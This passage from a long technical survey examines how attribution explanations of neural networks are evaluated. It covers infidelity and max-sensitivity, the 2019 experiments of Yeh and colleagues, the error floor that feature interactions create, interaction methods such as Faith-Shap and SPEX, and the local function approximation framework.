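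The proposition does not address the case k = d, where the evaluator removes everything and the formula divides by zero. KernelSHAP treats this infinite weight as a constraint, so the scores must satisfy completeness exactly, and the regression fits the other subsets as closely as possible. The regression needs this constraint to produce Shapley values. For the product of two features, the only subsets with a finite weight are the two single removals, and fitting those alone gives occlusion-1's scores of 1 and 1. Requiring the scores to add up to 1 gives the Shapley values of ½ and ½.

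Yeh and colleagues present these results as a unification. Methods that seemed to rest on unrelated ideas each minimize infidelity for a different perturbation distribution, and a new distribution yields a new method. But choosing one of these distributions also determines which method will score best, and later critics objected that this makes the evaluation circular.

### Entering the two kinds of scores

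The formula as it stands needs local scores, because baseline-oriented scores are already multiplied by the change. If the evaluator removes the second investment in the investment model and enters its baseline-oriented score unchanged, the prediction is 1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million, instead of $10,000.

Yeh and colleagues correct this by replacing the amounts in I with switches. If the evaluator removes a feature, its switch is 1; otherwise it is 0. The prediction is then the sum of the removed features' scores, as in sensitivity-n. This also helps with black pixels. Removing a black pixel does not change its value but still sets its switch to 1, so the matrix of switches may have an inverse where the original matrix does not.

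Switches work only for perturbations that move features to their baseline. A fraction is the natural extension for features moved only part of the way. Captum's *Metrics*, the documentation for an attribution library's evaluation functions, describes an option that divides the change in each feature by its distance from the baseline. Users must turn this option on for baseline-oriented scores and off for local ones. Some methods can return either kind. For example, integrated gradients gives local scores if the user skips the final multiplication by the feature's change. A user who sets the option wrongly still gets a number, with no sign that the units were mismatched.

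### The rescaling factor

Even scores of the right kind can be in arbitrary units. Guided backpropagation, for instance, modifies the gradient by passing only positive signals back through the network's ReLU units, and the result no longer estimates a rate of change. Squared error would penalise such a method for its scale, even if its scores had the right proportions. Yeh and colleagues therefore apply what they call optimal scaling. Gevaert and colleagues write it out as a factor β that multiplies the predictions:

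β = E[(I·φ) Δ] / E[(I·φ)²]

This is the multiplier that makes the infidelity of a given explanation as small as possible. Substituting it into the definition gives

rescaled infidelity = E[Δ²] · (1 − r²)

where r is a correlation between predicted and actual falls, calculated without first subtracting their averages.

Rescaling makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it gives up much of what squared error had added to sensitivity-n. Doubling every score no longer matters, and neither does reversing every sign, because β can be negative. Take the additive model from the previous section, in which removing the three features lowers the output by 3, 2 and 1, and test explanations on the three possible pairs of features:

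| Scores | Correlation | Infidelity | Infidelity with β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, −2, −3 | 1 | 64 | 2.56 |
| −3, −2, −1 | −1 | 66.7 | 0 |

Plain infidelity rejects both faulty explanations. Rescaled infidelity still detects the one in the second row, which the correlation misses. But rescaled infidelity gives a perfect result to the explanation in the third row, where every score has the right size but the wrong sign. Checking that β is positive would catch this error.

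The 2019 experiments include the rescaling, as does the definition that Gevaert and colleagues use. In Captum, it is optional and off by default. Two papers that report infidelity for the same method, model and perturbations may therefore have measured different quantities.

### The 2019 experiments

Yeh and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a wide residual network with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a network for ImageNet photographs. They used 1,000 random perturbations per image and averaged the results over 50 images. The baseline was zero throughout.

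They tested local scores on MNIST only, with the noisy baseline, and baseline-oriented scores on all three datasets, with square removal. In the table's square-removal columns, "gradient" therefore means the gradient multiplied by the input. "Smoothed" means they averaged the explanation over 200 points near the input, as SmoothGrad does. The last row is the explanation that minimises infidelity for each column's perturbations.

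| Method | MNIST, noisy baseline | MNIST, squares | CIFAR-10, squares | ImageNet, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.84 | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.75 | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 1.52 | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.13 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation, smoothed | 1.84 | 1.88 | 13.93 | 0.15 |
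| KernelSHAP | – | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Optimised explanation | **0.51** | **0.46** | **2.27** | **0.04** |

The optimised explanation has the lowest infidelity in every column, as Yeh and colleagues expected, since it is chosen to minimise infidelity. The size of its lead is more informative. On MNIST with square removal, its infidelity is less than a fifth of the gradient's and well under half of KernelSHAP's. A single score per pixel can therefore predict the effect of removing squares much better than the common methods do, so interactions between pixels don't explain all of those methods' errors.

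KernelSHAP comes second on both datasets for which it has a result. It also estimates its scores by removing many groups of pixels, but it chooses the groups differently. On ImageNet it produced only noise, even with the merged pixels, so the table has no entry for it. To check Proposition 2.5, Yeh and colleagues repeated the comparison with KernelSHAP's own perturbations, and KernelSHAP then had the lowest infidelity.

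The CIFAR-10 column looks less like a ranking. Rescaled infidelity has a ceiling, E[Δ²], which is the value for an explanation that scores every pixel zero. Three different methods score 15.99, 16.03 and 15.99. They might be this close because all three are near the ceiling, which would mean they predict almost nothing about the effect of removing squares. A row for the all-zero explanation would have shown whether they are.

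### Evidence from altered networks

A second experiment used an existing check on whether explanations depend on the model at all. Yeh and colleagues replaced the weights in the final layer of a ResNet-50 with random ones and compared the explanations before and after. The rank correlation between the two should be low, since the altered network no longer makes the same predictions for the same reasons.

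With signed scores, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18 for every method. With absolute values, which many heatmaps display, it was 0.28 for the explanation optimised for square removal and between 0.57 and 0.62 for the gradient, integrated gradients and their smoothed versions. Yeh and colleagues took this as evidence that low infidelity goes with faithfulness. That evidence comes mostly from the absolute values, since the smoothed gradient did slightly better than the optimised explanation on signed scores.

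They also compared an ordinary MNIST network with one trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. They argued on theoretical grounds that such training reduces the model's curvature. A gradient perfectly describes a model that has no curvature, so less curvature should mean lower infidelity.

Infidelity fell on the resistant network from 2.42 to 0.36 for the gradient, from 1.20 to 0.14 for KernelSHAP and from 0.46 to 0.06 for the optimised explanation. It fell by a factor of about 7 to 9, even for methods that do not rely on gradients. A simpler explanation for much of this drop may be that the resistant network's output changes less when squares are removed. That would make E[Δ²] smaller and lower every method's infidelity, whether or not the explanations capture a larger share of the change. Dividing infidelity by E[Δ²] would separate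 the two effects.

### The human study

The experiments described so far compare one calculation with another. Yeh and colleagues also wanted to know whether explanations with low infidelity help people understand a model. Testing this requires a model whose predictions have a known basis.

They made pictures with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network on pictures whose photograph and caption always agreed, and it learned to rely on the photograph. It was 90% accurate with only the photograph and no better than chance with only the caption. While training another network, they replaced the photograph with one of the wrong class 60% of the time. It learned to rely on the caption, and was 98% accurate with only the caption and at chance with only the photograph.

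Sixteen people then saw pictures in which the photograph and caption agreed, along with the network's prediction and an explanation of it. They had to say whether the network relied on the photograph or the caption. Each person did eight tasks, one for each combination of two networks and four explanations.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 50% |
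| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimised explanation | 0.00 | 88% |

Accuracy rises as infidelity falls, and Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with human judgement. With 16 people and two networks, each explanation received 32 answers, and the percentages correspond to 15, 16, 17 and 28 correct ones. Guessing would produce about 16, and the first three methods differ by only one answer at each step, so almost all the evidence for the conclusion comes from the optimised explanation.

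That explanation had an unusual advantage. Yeh and colleagues optimised it for two perturbations, removing the left half and removing the right half, and these halves were also the two possible answers to the question participants were asked. For zero infidelity, the scores in each half only had to predict the effect of removing that half, so the heatmap in effect showed participants the answer.

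The study does show that people could read the answer from such a map but not from the three standard ones. It would be stronger evidence for infidelity in general if people had chosen between the halves using a map optimised for some other perturbation, such as small squares.

### Max-sensitivity

An explanation may predict the model's output well and still change drastically when the input changes by an amount nobody would notice. Such instability makes it hard to trust, and it gives an attacker a way to alter an explanation while the picture looks the same. Yeh and colleagues measure it with max-sensitivity:

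SENS = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within distance r of x

They first rescale each explanation to the same overall size. In the experiments, they sampled 50 random points, with no pixel changed by more than r = 0.1, and took the largest difference. Because a random search can miss the worst case, this gives a lower bound on the true maximum.

An older measure of robustness divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the two inputs. This ratio can be unbounded for a ReLU network, because the gradient jumps at the boundary between two linear pieces, no matter how close the inputs on either side are. Max-sensitivity is finite as long as the scores are finite.

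A constant explanation scores a perfect zero on this measure, so nobody should minimise it alone. Some sensitivity may also be correct, because a faithful explanation has to differ between two similar inputs if the model responds to them differently. Yeh and colleagues therefore asked how far one can reduce sensitivity without losing fidelity.

Too much sensitivity, however, is bad for fidelity. "On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" proves that if an explanation varies much more than the model does around some input, its infidelity must be high at some nearby point. The model's output changes are similar across the neighbourhood, so an explanation whose predictions vary widely cannot match all of them.

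### When smoothing lowers both measures

Their remedy is to replace each explanation with a weighted average of the explanations at nearby inputs. SmoothGrad is the case where the explanation is the gradient and the weights are Gaussian, but the same averaging can be applied to any explanation method.

An invented function of two numbers, a and b, shows why averaging gradients might help. Its gradient switches between (1, 0) and (0, 1) each time the distance between a and b passes a whole number. At (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b is irrelevant. But raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaged over a large area, the gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts that the output rises by 2 when b rises by 4. The plain gradient is more accurate for very small steps from (20, 11.9), because a tiny change in b there doesn't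 change the output.

Two theorems make the idea precise. Theorem 4.1 states that the smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity at x is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation around x. Theorem 4.2 gives a bound on infidelity:

smoothed infidelity ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original around x

C₁ measures how much the model's response to a perturbation varies across the neighbourhood, relative to the size of the explanation's errors. It is small if the model behaves consistently while the explanation fluctuates. C₂ measures how much of the error at nearby points remains after averaging. It is 1 if the errors do not cancel at all and close to 0 if overestimates and underestimates balance.

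Smoothing is therefore guaranteed to reduce infidelity, relative to the neighbourhood average, if C₂ is below 1 − 2√C₁. With C₁ = 0.04, for example, C₂ must be below 0.6. The result holds only for C₁ below ¼, although the theorem as printed allows values up to 1/√2, or about 0.71. At ¼ the bound's denominator is zero, and above ¼ the bound is negative, so no squared error could satisfy it.

The experiments mostly fit the theory. For local gradients on MNIST, smoothing cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Both measures fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons in the paper's table, and in each of the other two one measure stayed the same, although Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improved both for every method on every dataset. On ImageNet, infidelity fell by no more than 0.01. As the smoothing radius on MNIST grew from 0.1 to 2, max-sensitivity kept falling,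 but infidelity fell and then rose.

Low infidelity does not guarantee a stable explanation either. On ImageNet, the explanation optimised for square removal had the lowest infidelity of all the methods but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33 compared with 1.16 for the gradient.

Later work has narrowed the claim that robustness and faithfulness need not conflict. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations. Explanations of a robust model are robust without losing faithfulness, but for other models, making explanations robust may make them less faithful.

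Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, found simple functions for which SmoothGrad does not help. They measured faithfulness as closeness to the gradient, and robustness as the average squared difference between explanations of different inputs. For a sum of cubes, more smoothing reduced faithfulness without changing robustness. For a sum of exponentials, it could make both worse.

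A short calculation explains these results. The derivative of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation δ gives 3x² + 3δ². Every score rises by 3δ², so the differences between inputs stay the same while the distance from the true gradient grows. For the exponential function, averaging multiplies every score by a constant greater than 1, which increases both the differences and the distance.

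These examples are consistent with the theorems of Yeh and colleagues. If faithfulness means closeness to the gradient, the gradient is perfect and smoothing can only make it less faithful. Infidelity with large perturbations instead measures how well an attribution summarises the model's behaviour over a wider region, and an average can provide a good summary. Sarpong and Commey therefore see the real tension as between fidelity to the model at the input itself and fidelity averaged over the neighbourhood that the perturbations define.

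Whether to smooth then depends partly on whether the fluctuations reflect the network's actual behavior. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. A noisy gradient can therefore accurately describe a network that behaves erratically, and smoothing it produces an explanation of a different, smoother function.

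## What it costs to assume that feature effects add up

Sensitivity-n and infidelity both use attribution scores to predict how the model's output changes when features are perturbed, by adding up one term per feature. If the features' actual effects do not add up this way, even the best possible scores will predict some changes wrongly. Part of a bad result may therefore come from the model rather than the explanation, and a single reported number does not separate the two.

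### Additivity and linearity

The sum can rest on two assumptions, and people often use "linear" for both. Additivity means that the effect of changing several features together equals the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. Linearity in a feature means that the effect of changing it is proportional to the size of the change.

Removal tests require only that feature effects add up. Each feature is either present or absent, so one score is enough to describe the difference, even if the model is nonlinear in between. Noise tests change each feature by many different amounts, so they also require each feature's effect to be linear.

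The function f(x) = x² shows the difference. It has only one feature, so there is nothing that could fail to add up. In a removal test, a baseline-oriented score of x² predicts the one possible removal exactly. Now suppose the test instead subtracts Gaussian noise I with standard deviation σ. The actual fall is x² − (x − I)² = 2xI − I², and a local score φ predicts φI. The average of I² is σ², the average of I³ is zero and the average of I⁴ is 3σ⁴, so

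infidelity = (φ − 2x)² σ² + 3σ⁴

The best score is the gradient, 2x, which leaves an error of 3σ⁴. This error is 0.0048 at σ = 0.2 and 3 at σ = 1. At x = 1, these are about 3% and 43% of the mean squared drop in the output.

The product x₁ · x₂ is the reverse case. It is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, but the two effects don't add up. With independent Gaussian noise in both features, even the best scores have an error of σ⁴. A test that adds noise to all features at once can be affected by both problems, and a poor result does not show which one caused it.

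Under the formal definition that Mehrotra and colleagues use, a group of features interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of terms that each leave out at least one feature in the group. By this definition, x₁ · x₂ has an interaction and x₁² + x₂² has none, although both are nonlinear.

Very small noise can hide interactions altogether. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the gradient predicts every change exactly as long as the noise stays within one piece. For example, the minimum of two numbers has gradient (1, 0) at the point (1, 3). Removing either feature lowers the output by 1, but removing both also lowers it by only 1, half the sum of the separate effects. Mehrotra and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for interacting pixels with second derivatives, which are zero inside each linear piece, so they first had to replace the ReLU units with a smoother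 function.

### The same explanations ranked in opposite orders

Consider the model

f = 3 · x₁ + 4 · x₂ · x₃

at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The output is 7, and it is 0 at the baseline. Removing x₁ alone lowers the output by 3. Removing either x₂ or x₃ wipes out the product and lowers it by 4, so occlusion-1 gives scores of (3, 4, 4). The Shapley value splits the product evenly and gives (3, 2, 2). Integrated gradients agree with it, because the gradient for x₂ rises steadily from 0 to 4 along the path and averages 2.

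| Features removed | Actual fall | Occlusion-1 predicts | Shapley predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| x₃ | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| All three | 7 | 11 | 7 |

An evaluator who removes one feature at a time and an evaluator who removes pairs will reach opposite conclusions:

| Test | Occlusion-1: correlation | Occlusion-1: squared error | Shapley: correlation | Shapley: squared error | Scores with no error |
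|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 1 | 0 | −1 | 8/3 | (3, 4, 4) |
| Pairs | −1 | 16/3 | 1 | 8/3 | (5, 2, 2) |

The correlations are this extreme because x₂ and x₃ are interchangeable. Each list of three numbers therefore has only two distinct values, and two distinct points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation has to be 1 or −1. With many features it would be less extreme, but interactions can still reverse the ranking of two methods as the subsets grow. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem discussed in the next section.

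The disagreement comes from asking for a single number to describe x₂'s contribution, when removing x₂ lowers the output by 4 if x₃ is present and by nothing if x₃ is already gone. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers.

The scores (5, 2, 2) in the last column of the table have zero error on pairs, but they give x₁ a score of 5 even though it takes part in no interaction and always contributes exactly 3. The three pairs give three equations for the three unknown scores, and the solution assigns part of the interaction to x₁. Scores with zero error can therefore be wrong even for a feature whose effect is simple.

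### How much of the error belongs to the explanation

With squared error, it is possible to separate the model's share from the explanation's. Let φ* be the scores with the lowest infidelity, which least squares provides. Write Δ for the actual fall, as before, and e for the difference φ − φ*. For every perturbation,

I·φ − Δ = (I·φ* − Δ) + I·e

Squaring the right-hand side and averaging gives the infidelity of φ*, the average of (I·e)², and a cross term:

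2 eᵀ (E[I Iᵀ] φ* − E[I Δ])

The bracket is zero, because E[I Iᵀ] φ* = E[I Δ] is the equation that defines φ*. This leaves

INFD(φ) = INFD(φ*) + (φ − φ*)ᵀ E[I Iᵀ] (φ − φ*)

INFD(φ*) is the lowest infidelity any attribution can reach. In a removal test, it measures how far the model departs from additivity on the perturbations tried. In a noise test, it also includes the effect of curvature, such as the 3σ⁴ for x². Any infidelity above this minimum is the explanation's own error, which is zero if its scores match φ*.

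In the three-feature model, suppose the test draws all seven non-empty subsets with equal probability. Each feature is in four of them and each pair of features is in two, so the equations for φ* are

4φ₁ + 2φ₂ + 2φ₃ = 24
2φ₁ + 4φ₂ + 2φ₃ = 22
2φ₁ + 2φ₂ + 4φ₃ = 22

where each right-hand side is the sum of the falls for the subsets that contain that feature. The solution is φ* = (3.5, 2.5, 2.5).

| Scores | Infidelity | Floor | Own error |
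|---|---|---|---|
| φ* (3.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 10/7 | 10/7 | 0 |
| Shapley (3, 2, 2) | 16/7 | 10/7 | 6/7 |
| Occlusion-1 (3, 4, 4) | 32/7 | 10/7 | 22/7 |

More than half of the Shapley value's infidelity here is the floor.

The floor depends on the perturbations as well as on the model. It was zero for single removals and for pairs, even though x₂ and x₃ interact strongly, because in each case some set of scores fitted all three falls. The interaction raised the floor above zero only when one set of scores had to fit subsets of different sizes.

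### Comparing models, inputs and methods

The floor makes infidelity values from different models or inputs hard to compare. For the additive model g = 3 · x₁ + 2 · x₂ + 2 · x₃, again at (1, 1, 1), the scores (3.5, 2.5, 2.5) are each 0.5 too high, and their infidelity over the seven subsets is 6/7. For the model with the product, the same scores are the best possible, but their infidelity is 10/7. Comparing only these two values would make the flawed explanation look better.

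The same risk arises in real comparisons. In the adversarial-training experiment of Yeh and colleagues, even the optimised explanation, which approximates φ*, had a much lower infidelity on the resistant network than on the ordinary one. The lowest achievable infidelity therefore differed greatly between the two networks, so a method's lower infidelity on the resistant network is not evidence that it explains that network better.

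A high value on a single model is ambiguous for the same reason. The attribution method may have produced bad scores, or one score per feature may be too simple to describe this model, in which case switching to another method will not help much.

The best defence of infidelity is that its users mostly want to choose between explanations of the same prediction, and the floor does not affect that choice. With the same model, input and perturbations, the floor is the same for every explanation, so it cancels when one infidelity is subtracted from another. It also cancels when comparing averages over many inputs, provided that every method explains the same ones. The ranking of methods therefore depends only on the error they add to the floor.

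The MNIST results with square removal partly support this defence. If the optimised explanation came close to the floor there, most of the infidelity of KernelSHAP and gradient × input was avoidable. But an explanation with hundreds of free scores can overfit a finite sample of perturbations, so the estimate is reliable only if the explanation is scored on different perturbations from those used to fit it.

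The defence applies to differences between methods but not to ratios. In the three-feature model, occlusion-1 has twice the infidelity of the Shapley value, but nearly four times the error after the floor is subtracted from both. A large floor makes the percentage differences between methods look small.

"Own error" also means distance from φ*, which isn't necessarily the most accurate description of the model. The Shapley value and occlusion-1 both give x₁ its correct contribution of 3, while φ* gives it 3.5. The scores with the lowest infidelity are those that predict best over the chosen perturbations, and here predictions improve when x₁'s score includes some of the product's effect.

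### Giving interactions their own scores

Another response to the floor is to score groups of features as well as single features. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) does this for groups up to a chosen size. It predicts the output for a set of remaining features by adding the scores of every group that lies entirely within the set, and it uses weighted least squares to find the scores that fit best.

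If pairs of features can also get scores, one explanation predicts the three-feature model's output correctly for every subset, so the error no longer has a floor. It gives 3 to x₁, 4 to the pair x₂ and x₃, and zero to everything else.

The resulting method depends on the weights. Giving every subset the same weight and allowing a constant term leads to the Banzhaf value for single features and the Faith-Banzhaf index for groups. The Banzhaf value is a feature's average effect over all subsets of the other features. In the three-feature model it is (3, 2, 2), so the constant term restores the correct score for x₁. The Shapley weights from the previous section lead to Faith-Shap, whose scores must add up exactly to the total change.

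Tsai and colleagues illustrate the gain with a team of up to eleven people. A person working alone earns nothing. A team of two or more earns one unit per member, minus 0.2 for every pair of members, because pairs sometimes fail to cooperate. The payoff rises to 3 for a team of five or six and falls back to zero for all eleven. The Shapley value divides the full team's payoff of zero equally, so every member scores zero and the predicted payoff is zero for every team. Faith-Shap with pairs gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191. For a team of five this predicts about 2.84, close to the true 3. It is still wrong for a person working alone, predicting 0.95 when the payoff is zero.

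But adding pair scores doesn't guarantee a better prediction. An older index, Shapley-Taylor, scores each person by what they achieve alone. In this example it gives every person and every pair a score of zero, so it predicts no better than the plain Shapley value.

The main obstacle is the number of feature groups. A standard photograph of 50,176 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. Mehrotra and colleagues call Faith-Shap impractical for images. Methods that list every possible group have rarely been used with more than about 20 features.

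### Variance explained over random masks

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extended interaction scores to inputs with about 1,000 features and tested the results on random masks. A mask removes a random selection of features, with each feature as likely to go as to stay, and the explanation has to predict the model score for what remains. The measure is

R² = 1 − (mean squared prediction error) / (variance of the model score over masks)

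An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average output, and a negative value means worse than that. Dividing by the variance removes the units that make raw infidelity hard to compare. The R² of the best additive scores shows how much of the model's behaviour an additive explanation can capture.

SPEX represents the output as a sum of parity terms. Each one belongs to a set of features, and its sign depends on whether the mask keeps an even or an odd number of them. For the three-feature model, let s be −1 for a feature that is kept and +1 for one that is removed. Then

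f = 2.5 − 1.5 s₁ − s₂ − s₃ + s₂s₃

Over random masks, the parity terms are uncorrelated, so the variance is the sum of their squared coefficients, 2.25 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5.25. The single-feature terms account for 4.25 of this, so the best additive explanation has an R² of 0.81. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.19.

A real input has too many possible terms to estimate one by one, so SPEX relies on the observation that only a few are large. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover a message from a noisy signal. Each large term produces a recognisable pattern of signs in the model's responses, and decoding that pattern identifies the features in the term.

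Kang and colleagues tested explanations on three tasks. In the first, a small language model classified film reviews by sentiment, with words as features. In the other two, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters answered questions from DROP, which require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. For these two, the model score measured how likely the model's original answer remained after masking. Each explanation was scored on 10,000 random masks per input. The table shows some of the average R² values. The additive column uses Banzhaf values, which are the coefficients that least squares gives for this kind of mask, and the pairs column uses Faith-Banzhaf.

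| Task and input length | SHAP | Additive | With pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | −0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | −5.29 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
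| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

The additive column shows how much is lost on real models by assuming that effects add up. On short HotpotQA prompts, additive scores capture 38% of the variance, so no method that gives each sentence one number can capture the other 62% or so. This makes sense for questions whose answer depends on two or three sentences together. Additive scores do much better on short film reviews, but they still miss combinations such as "never fails". In "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX assigns it to the pair.

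Pair scores recover much of the loss when they are feasible to compute. On HotpotQA prompts of 32 to 63 sentences, they do slightly better than SPEX, whose main advantage is that it still works on longer inputs.

A negative R² in the SHAP column doesn't show that KernelSHAP estimated the Shapley values badly. Kang and colleagues explain the poor results by noting that Shapley values are defined to add up to the total change, not to predict the outputs in between. The random masks remove about half of the features, whereas the Shapley weights are largest for inputs that are almost intact or almost empty.

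Because random masks remove about half of the input, a high R² also doesn't show that an explanation is accurate for small deletions. For a 300-word review, nearly all random masks remove between 130 and 170 words. An explanation could predict the model's output on these fragments well and still be wrong about the effect of deleting one or two words from the full review.

The perfect result for the shortest reviews is weaker evidence than it looks. SPEX used an average of 370 terms to explain reviews of 8 to 15 words, more than a third of all possible terms. For inputs of 8 to 11 words it took 16,128 samples, although such inputs have at most 2,048 different masks. The explanation is then close to a lookup table of the model's outputs, and most of the test masks were already among the samples. For the longest reviews SPEX used about 82 terms, fewer than one for every ten words, so its R²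 of 0.71 there reflects real compression.

### Fewer model calls, and structures the methods miss

SPEX needs between 16,000 and 43,000 runs of the model per input at these settings. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same R² with about a tenth as many runs. It builds on the observation that large interactions among several features usually come with large effects for smaller groups of the same features. Gradient-boosted trees, which build a prediction from many small decision trees, are good at learning this structure, so ProxySPEX trains them on the model's responses to random masks and reads the interaction terms off the trees. About 200 terms were enough to keep the accuracy of the full set.

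Butler and colleagues scored the explanations on 1,000 test masks per input, using the same three tasks and a fourth that matches images to captions. ProxySPEX had an R² about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO, a regression that produces sparse additive scores. With more training masks, ProxySPEX continued to improve after LASSO had stopped. An error floor should produce this plateau in LASSO, because more data makes the additive scores more precise but cannot make the model additive.

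The shortcut fails if a large group of features interacts but smaller subsets of that group do not. In a simulation with ten five-feature interactions and no lower-order effects, the trees performed poorly.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, study the smallest example on which pair scores fail. The function outputs the parity of three random bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two of the bits gives no information about the output. Any two bits interact in one direction when the third is 0 and equally strongly in the opposite direction when it is 1, so the average interaction of every pair is zero. Some pair indices therefore return zero, and others return spurious values of ¼ or −¼.

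Aghilar and colleagues place Faith-Shap among the indices that return zero, which is correct if the explanation also includes a score for the triple. If it stops at pairs, the formula of Tsai and colleagues gives each pair ¼ or −¼, since the scores still have to add up to the total change. Either way, pair scores have the same problem with three-way effects that single scores have with pairs. SPEX could represent this function with one parity term for all three bits because its terms are not limited to pairs.

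A related line of work describes a language model's output with AND interactions, which take effect when all the words in a group are present, and OR interactions, which take effect when at least one is. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that such an explanation can predict the output for all 2ⁿ ways of masking n words. Any function of 2ⁿ masks can be reproduced exactly with 2ⁿ coefficients, so the number of interactions needed is more informative than the exact match. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that a prompt usually needs only 50 to 150.

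A list of that length is still hard to read. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both name this as a limitation, and R² does not penalize it. On HotpotQA, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf did. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations don't indicate how the marked pieces of text combine. Agreement with them shows that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not whether it found the right interactions between them.

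## Whether the choice of perturbations decides the winner

For any perturbation distribution, some list of attribution scores has the lowest possible infidelity, and a method can be designed to produce it. Yeh and colleagues proved that several established methods already do this for particular distributions, and they presented the result as a unification. It also leaves the test open to the objection that it is circular. Occlusion-1 is perfect if the evaluator removes one feature at a time, and the gradient is nearly perfect if the evaluator adds very small noise. Both results follow from the definitions, whatever the model. If most popular methods are optimal or nearly so for some distribution, the choice of perturbations could decide which method wins.

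### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the connection to eight methods. They treat an attribution as a linear model g that stands in for the real model f around one input. The explanation is the g that minimises

E[loss(f, g, x, ξ)]

where ξ is a random change to the input x. The rule for drawing ξ defines the neighbourhood, and the loss measures how far g is from f on the changed inputs. Han and colleagues call this local function approximation.

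| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Add Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Add Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | Add Gaussian noise, in the limit of zero size | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | Scale the input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | Scale the input by a factor approaching 1 | Gradient matching |
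| LIME | Remove random groups, favouring inputs close to the original | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Remove random groups, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion-1 | Remove one feature | Squared error |

LIME removes random groups of features and fits a weighted regression to the model's outputs. C-LIME is a variant for continuous data that adds noise instead. Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, while gradient matching compares their slopes.

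A method that matches gradients over some neighbourhood may not have the lowest infidelity there, because infidelity measures squared error on outputs. This limits the charge of circularity. Suppose an evaluator tests f(x) = x² at x = 1 by scaling the input by a random factor between 0 and 1, the neighbourhood integrated gradients uses. The local score with the lowest infidelity is 1.25, but integrated gradients gives 1. With several features, scaling moves the input along a single line, so the test checks only one weighted sum of the scores and cannot single out any method.

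Some popular methods do not correspond to any neighbourhood in the framework, including guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a network's internal feature maps. DeepLIFT, for instance, can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. These methods can still do well on a particular test, as DeepLIFT does when the only requirement is completeness.

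### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. It starts from the smallest worst-case loss that any explanation in the chosen class G, here the linear models, can achieve over the whole input domain:

d(f, G) = min over g of (max over x of the loss between f and g at x)

The theorem states that for any explanation that does well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least d(f, G).

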